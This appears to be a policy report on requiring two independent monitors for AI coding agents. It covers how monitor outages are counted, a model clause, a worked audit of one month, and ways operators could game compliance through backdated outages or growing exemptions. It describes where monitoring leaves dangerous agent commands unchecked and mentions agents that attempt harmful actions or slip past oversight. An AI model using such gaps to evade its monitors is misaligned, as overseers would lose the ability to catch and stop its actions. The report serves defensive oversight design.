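A monitor that reads transcripts can later review those from a period when it was off, whereas a pump can't cool a reactor after the fact. Anthropic did this kind of retrospective review when it had a model search eleven months of contractor conversations.

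A software monitor that was turned off can be run later on the activity it missed only if the company kept records of the whole period. The records must include everything the monitor needs, such as the user's instructions and the output of each command, and must be stored where the agent couldn't alter them. If one setting turns off both the monitor and the records, the missed activity can't be checked later.

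A later scan can't block commands that have already run. In the earlier example, an agent attempts 500 dangerous actions while A is off, and B stops 450 of them. Running A over the records afterwards would find about 45 of the other 50, but by then the company might not be able to undo the harm. The scan also can't show what would have happened if A had been on, because an agent that A had blocked might have given up or tried something worse.

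For a detection-only monitor, it makes more sense to set a deadline than to require continuous running. Suppose a monitor must review every transcript within 24 hours. If it stops from ten until two and catches up by the evening, it has met the requirement, and the pause wasn't a meaningful outage. If it stops for three days, many transcripts miss the deadline. It should still review them, but the company was short of a monitor for that period. The payment card rule similarly treats a late search as part of the response to a failure.

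The deadline has to be short enough for the review to be useful. With a deadline of a year, a monitor could be off for eleven months and still comply.

### Which differences change the count

A blocking monitor also has a deadline, since it must check a command before the command runs. Both kinds of monitor can therefore follow the same rule, which is that a monitor counts for a command if it checks that command by its deadline. This is still an operable count. The main difference from the nuclear version is that it counts by command instead of by whether a device was working at a given hour.

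| Difference from physical equipment | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Copies and similar models miss the same actions | The test of whether two monitors are independent enough to count as two |
| A setting can disable a monitor for part of the traffic | The count, which has to be made for each command or route |
| A loss can be silent | The duty to detect it and to establish when it began; an unnoticed loss still doesn't count |
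| A spare copy is cheap and quick to start | How long the rule should excuse an outage, especially a planned one |
| A monitor can check old records | The count for detection-only monitors, if they meet a deadline |

Whether a stopped software monitor counts depends on whether the agent has to wait for it to start. Many programs are idle until a request arrives, and a monitor that starts automatically for each command, while the system holds that command back, is as operable as an emergency pump on standby. An AI company might still argue for the installed count because software starts so quickly. But even if A could have been running again in a minute, the agent didn't wait for it in the four-hour case, so A didn't count.

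## Writing the requirement for AI monitors and auditing against it

A rule that counts the monitors on each command has to work alongside the laws and company policies that AI developers already follow. Some of these come close to requiring two monitors, while others cover only one stage, such as a model's training.

### Laws and company commitments

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already requires two human checks for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a camera feed. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have each confirmed it. If one of them is away, the match has to wait, because an absent person does not count toward the two. The Act also allows a standing exemption from the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national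 law treats that check as disproportionate.

Article 15(4) is looser. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists redundancy, including backup plans, as one way to achieve this. A company could choose another way, so an auditor couldn't use this article alone to demand a second monitor.

Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market. The rules might therefore not cover an incident like the ones during AISI's hacking exercises.

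California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* names the Frontier Compliance Framework as the company's document for that law. The better-known Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy". An auditor should check which of the two contains a promise about monitors, because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy more freely, as Anthropic did in February 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the California law and the EU Act. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around the company's oversight.

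OpenAI's rules for its own research are more specific. In August 2026, it stated that its monitoring "is required for all RL [reinforcement learning] training and evaluations involving tools" for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Read literally, this means a training run that continued through a four-hour monitoring outage would break the requirement, even if a manager had approved the upgrade.

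In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a broader commitment in vaguer terms. OpenAI now monitors frontier models in "most" deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. It also has four layers of protection meant to "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". That wording would be hard to audit as a requirement, because a company could switch off one of the four layers and still say it didn't depend on any single safeguard.

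OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI calls this proposal an "aspirational north star". *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines by 卜, says that a training run should pause automatically if nobody responds in time to a priority alert, and that the company should be ready to pause every affected run when a new problem might invalidate the safety case. If the case relied on two monitors, losing one of them could be such a problem.

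The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. They would therefore not apply to the coding agent in the four-hour case. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which might eventually set a shared rule for deployed agents.

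### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration written for this report and isn't taken from any law or company policy. Its numbers are starting points for a drafter to change.

1. *Number.* Before an agent that can change a live system runs a command, two independent monitors must check the command, and each must be able to stop it.
2. *Operability.* A monitor counts only for commands that it received and could have stopped. It must have passed a test on the same route within the past seven days.
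3. *Independence.* Each monitor must catch at least half of the dangerous test commands that the other misses. No single setting may switch off both.
4. *Permission.* Only the person supervising the agent may approve switching a monitor off, and only after the other monitor has passed a test that day.
5. *Time limit.* The operator need not replace a missing monitor during the first 24 hours of an outage, as long as the outage is on record and the other monitor is operable. Excused time for both monitors together may not exceed 72 hours in any 12 months.
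6. *Substitute.* During an outage, software that the agent cannot change must block any command that nobody could reverse.
7. *Record.* The operator must record which monitors checked each command, and who approved each outage, when and why. The agent must have no means of altering the record.
8. *Notice.* Supervising staff must learn of an outage immediately. The regulator or customer must learn within three days of any outage that nobody declared and any command that ran unchecked.
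9. *No monitor left.* If no monitor can check a command, the system must hold the command until one can.
10. *Exemptions.* The operator may exempt named traffic from one monitor, but not from both, for up to 90 days at a time. Someone who does not benefit from the exemption must approve it and each renewal.
11. *Tests.* The operator may switch monitors off for a test if the agent cannot reach live systems, or if a separate monitor can end the test when the agent goes out of bounds.

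Under paragraph 2, a disabled monitor never counts. Paragraph 5 separately decides when the operator may run without a replacement.

### How strict to make each part

A drafter who required three monitors could delete the time limit, because the company could take one down and still have two. The objection is the cost of the extra computing. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If each monitor added that much, two would add 40% and three would add 60%. A cheaper rule would accept one blocking monitor and one detection-only monitor, but then nothing could stop the agent's commands while the blocking monitor was being upgraded.

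Someone watching the record of which commands a monitor received will notice most silent failures within minutes. The weekly test in paragraph 2 is for a rarer failure, in which the monitor receives every command and approves all of them. A daily test would find this failure sooner, but it would interrupt the agent's work more often, and developers who keep tuning a monitor on the same test commands may produce one that passes the test without getting better at monitoring.

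The test also has to cover the whole monitoring system, because a monitor with an excellent classifier can still fail if its alerts go to an address that nobody reads. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Three days later, it added a clarification that its red-teaming had covered one key component of a training monitor and not the full system.

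Independence takes the most testing to prove. If each monitor misses 10% of dangerous commands, a test with 500 of them yields only about 50 that a given monitor misses. If the other monitor catches 25 of those 50, its true catch rate on such commands could still be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. A stricter rule might require it to catch 80%, which would give better protection but might rule out most pairs of language models. A looser rule could accept any two monitors built on different models. That would be easy to audit, but the research on shared errors suggests it would also let in some pairs that make nearly the same mistakes.

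OpenAI's proposal for training runs gives the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist a veto each. A colleague must also look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent. This suits a decision to start months of training, but for a four-hour upgrade it would mostly encourage engineers to avoid asking for approval. At the other extreme, an engineer who can switch off a monitor without anyone's approval can react quickly when it malfunctions and blocks legitimate work. Paragraph 4 takes that power away, so the engineer should be allowed to stop the agent at any time as another quick option.

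The 24-hour limit gives staff time to repair an overnight breakdown. It is longer than the 11 hours calculated earlier for a single agent with two good monitors, so it is defensible only if the substitute in paragraph 6 blocks more than half of the dangerous commands. A company that can't show this should have a shorter limit. A company with a hundred agents behind the same monitor also needs a limit on the number of commands, because its time limit by the same calculation would be only seven minutes.

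Suspending the agent would be a stricter substitute than blocking irreversible commands, and it is realistic for research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of OpenAI's workloads stayed paused until the company had upgraded their environments. Customers who depend on an agent would find a pause that long much harder to accept. A looser rule could let the company choose its own substitute, but many companies would then rely on a tired human reviewer.

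OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping the record in tamper-proof storage, such as accounts in which nobody can change a file once it is written. Full transcripts would also let the company run a missing monitor over the old traffic later. Customers with confidential data may object to full transcripts, so a drafter could let the operator keep only the time of each command and each monitor's output. That is enough to audit the number of monitors, but not to run a missing monitor later. thezvi would also treat an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. Recording blocked attempts would give drafters the data they lack on how often agents try something dangerous.

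Companies could be required to notify a regulator of every outage. That would show outsiders how often monitors go down, but a serious report could be missed among hundreds about routine upgrades. The model clause requires prompt notice only of the serious cases. Companies could publish totals for the rest. Anthropic, for example, could include them in the Risk Reports it issues every three to six months.

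OpenAI has built a system close to the one paragraph 9 describes for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop them. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job gets an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that ID may continue. If Control Room goes down, the software refuses all requests, which engineers call failing closed.

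A drafter needs the same default for the monitors, because a crashed monitor can't send Control Room a request to stop the job. After a stop request, the model may keep producing output for up to 35 seconds, because the software stores recent approvals to cope with the volume. A thousand agents each issuing 240 commands an hour would run more than 2,000 commands in that time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. A looser clause could allow such a delay where a sudden stop would do harm, for example halfway through a payment run.

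### Exemptions and tests

A time limit on outages doesn't suit a standing exemption, so paragraph 10 instead requires someone to renew the exemption every 90 days and the other monitor to keep checking the exempt traffic. Vetted researchers might reasonably find renewal every 90 days a nuisance, and a drafter could give them a year. Forbidding exemptions altogether would be stricter, but a classifier that blocks legitimate security work would then push those users towards a less careful supplier.

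The requirement should also make the operator report exempt traffic as a share of all traffic, separately for each monitor. In February 2026, Anthropic listed better access controls for exempt users among its plans. Those controls would be useful, but an auditor also needs to know how much traffic exempt users produce.

Requiring two working monitors throughout every test would defeat the purpose of many evaluations. Exempting all tests would remove the requirement even from those like AISI's, in which agents reached real systems. Under paragraph 11, the requirement depends on what the agent can reach and whether something can stop it, so an operator gains nothing by calling ordinary work a test.

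As of July 2026, Anthropic gave outside evaluators access with "zero data retention" settings where they were eligible. This protects the evaluators' confidential material but leaves Anthropic with no sessions to search afterwards. A drafter could require the evaluator to keep the transcripts instead.

### An audit of 720 hours

Suppose an auditor examines one 30-day month, or 720 hours. The agent issues 100 commands an hour, day and night, which makes 72,000 in total. The rule requires two monitors, A and B, and the auditor finds four problems:

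- B was off for 6 declared hours, from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. one day, for an upgrade.
- On other days, B was off for 40 declared hours in a row while engineers tested how the agent behaved without it.
- A crashed at 2 p.m. during B's upgrade, and nobody noticed until midnight, 10 hours later.
- A standing exemption kept 3% of commands away from B all month.

The auditor first divides the month into periods according to which monitors were working. In the last column, each declared outage is excused for its first 24 hours, but only while the other monitor is working.

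| Period | Hours | Working monitors | Excused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 666 | A and B | No excuse needed |
| B's upgrade, before A crashed | 4 | A | Yes |
| B's upgrade, after A crashed | 2 | None | No |
| A still down, B back | 8 | B | No |
| First 24 hours of testing | 24 | A | Yes |
| Rest of the testing | 16 | A | No |

By installed count, compliance is 100%, because the company had both monitors all month.

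By operable count, only the 666 hours with both monitors can comply, and only for the 97% of commands that weren't exempt from B:

666 × 0.97 ÷ 720 = 89.7%

With excused outages, the auditor adds 4 hours of the upgrade and 24 hours of the testing:

(666 + 28) × 0.97 ÷ 720 = 93.5%

The 3% of commands that would not have reached B anyway still fail the requirement during the excused hours, because B's outage isn't the reason they weren't checked twice.

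The three percentages don't show the worst part of the month, when the agent ran 224 commands with no monitor. It ran 200 of them between 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. B was back from 4 p.m. to midnight, but A was still down and 3% of the 800 commands in that period were exempt from B, so another 24 went unmonitored. The exemption had been fairly harmless while A worked, because A still monitored the exempt commands.

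Those 224 commands are 0.3% of the month's traffic. If each monitor alone misses 10% of dangerous commands and the pair misses 1%, about 2.2% of all dangerous commands got through that month, and the unchecked 0.3% of traffic accounts for roughly a seventh of those missed commands. The company would still pass a contract with a 90% pass mark, because its score is 93.5%. The auditor should report unchecked commands separately, and a good score elsewhere shouldn't offset them.

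A test of A at 10 a.m. wouldn't have helped, since A was still working then. Under paragraph 9, however, the system would have held the 200 commands until B returned at 4 p.m., and the 24 exempt ones until someone repaired A. The agent would have stopped working, so staff would also have noticed the crash well before midnight.

The model clause would also excuse none of the 40 hours of testing if the agent could reach live systems during that time and no separate monitor watched the test's limits. That would leave only 4 excused hours and lower compliance to 90.3%. If someone had properly approved the 3% exemption, the exempt commands would comply whenever A checked them outside the testing, and compliance would rise to 93.1%. An auditor who reports a percentage therefore has to state how the rule treats tests and exemptions, or two companies with identical months could publish different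 scores.

### Signs of abuse

*Repeated renewals* are the easiest sign to find. A company might end each outage after 23 hours, run the monitor for an hour and then declare a new outage. The annual cap of 72 hours stops this after three rounds, but the pattern is worth checking even below the cap. The auditor can group outages by the work they were for. Five outages in a month may be normal if each was for a separate upgrade, but five for one unfinished upgrade suggest that the company wasn't ready to do the work when it switched the monitor off. Outages that often end just before the limit are suspicious for the same reason.

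*Outages declared afterwards* turn a violation into an excused gap. Suppose the audited company had found A's crash at midnight and entered an outage starting at 2 p.m. The 8 hours when B was working would then look excused, and compliance would rise from 93.5% to 94.6%. The auditor should compare the stated start of each outage with when the storage system saved the entry. Nobody can declare a breakdown before it happens, so a short delay is innocent. A pattern of late entries just after incidents or just before audits is more worrying. Under paragraph 5, an outage is excused only while it is on record, which removes most of the benefit of a late entry.

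A company's compliance score can stay steady while its exemptions grow. If the exempt share of commands rises by half a percentage point a month, it goes from 3% to 9% in a year, but a company that calculates compliance only on the remaining traffic will report no change. The auditor should include exempt commands in the total and check who has joined the exemption list. Some growth may be legitimate, for instance if a company takes on more security researchers. But if ordinary customers have moved to an exempt product because the monitored one kept blocking them, that suggests the monitor needs repair. The auditor should also check whether the same person approves every renewal within minutes of the request.

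*Logs that stop with the monitor* can make a month with an outage look fully monitored. If A writes its own log, it records nothing during the 10 hours when it is down, and a report based on that log would show that A checked every command it knew about. Anthropic's contractor platforms had a similar weakness. The auditor should therefore work from the model's own record of its commands. If that record also has a gap, cloud bills or network traffic may show whether the agent was running. If they show that it was, the auditor should count the missing hours as unmonitored unless the company has other evidence that the monitors were working.
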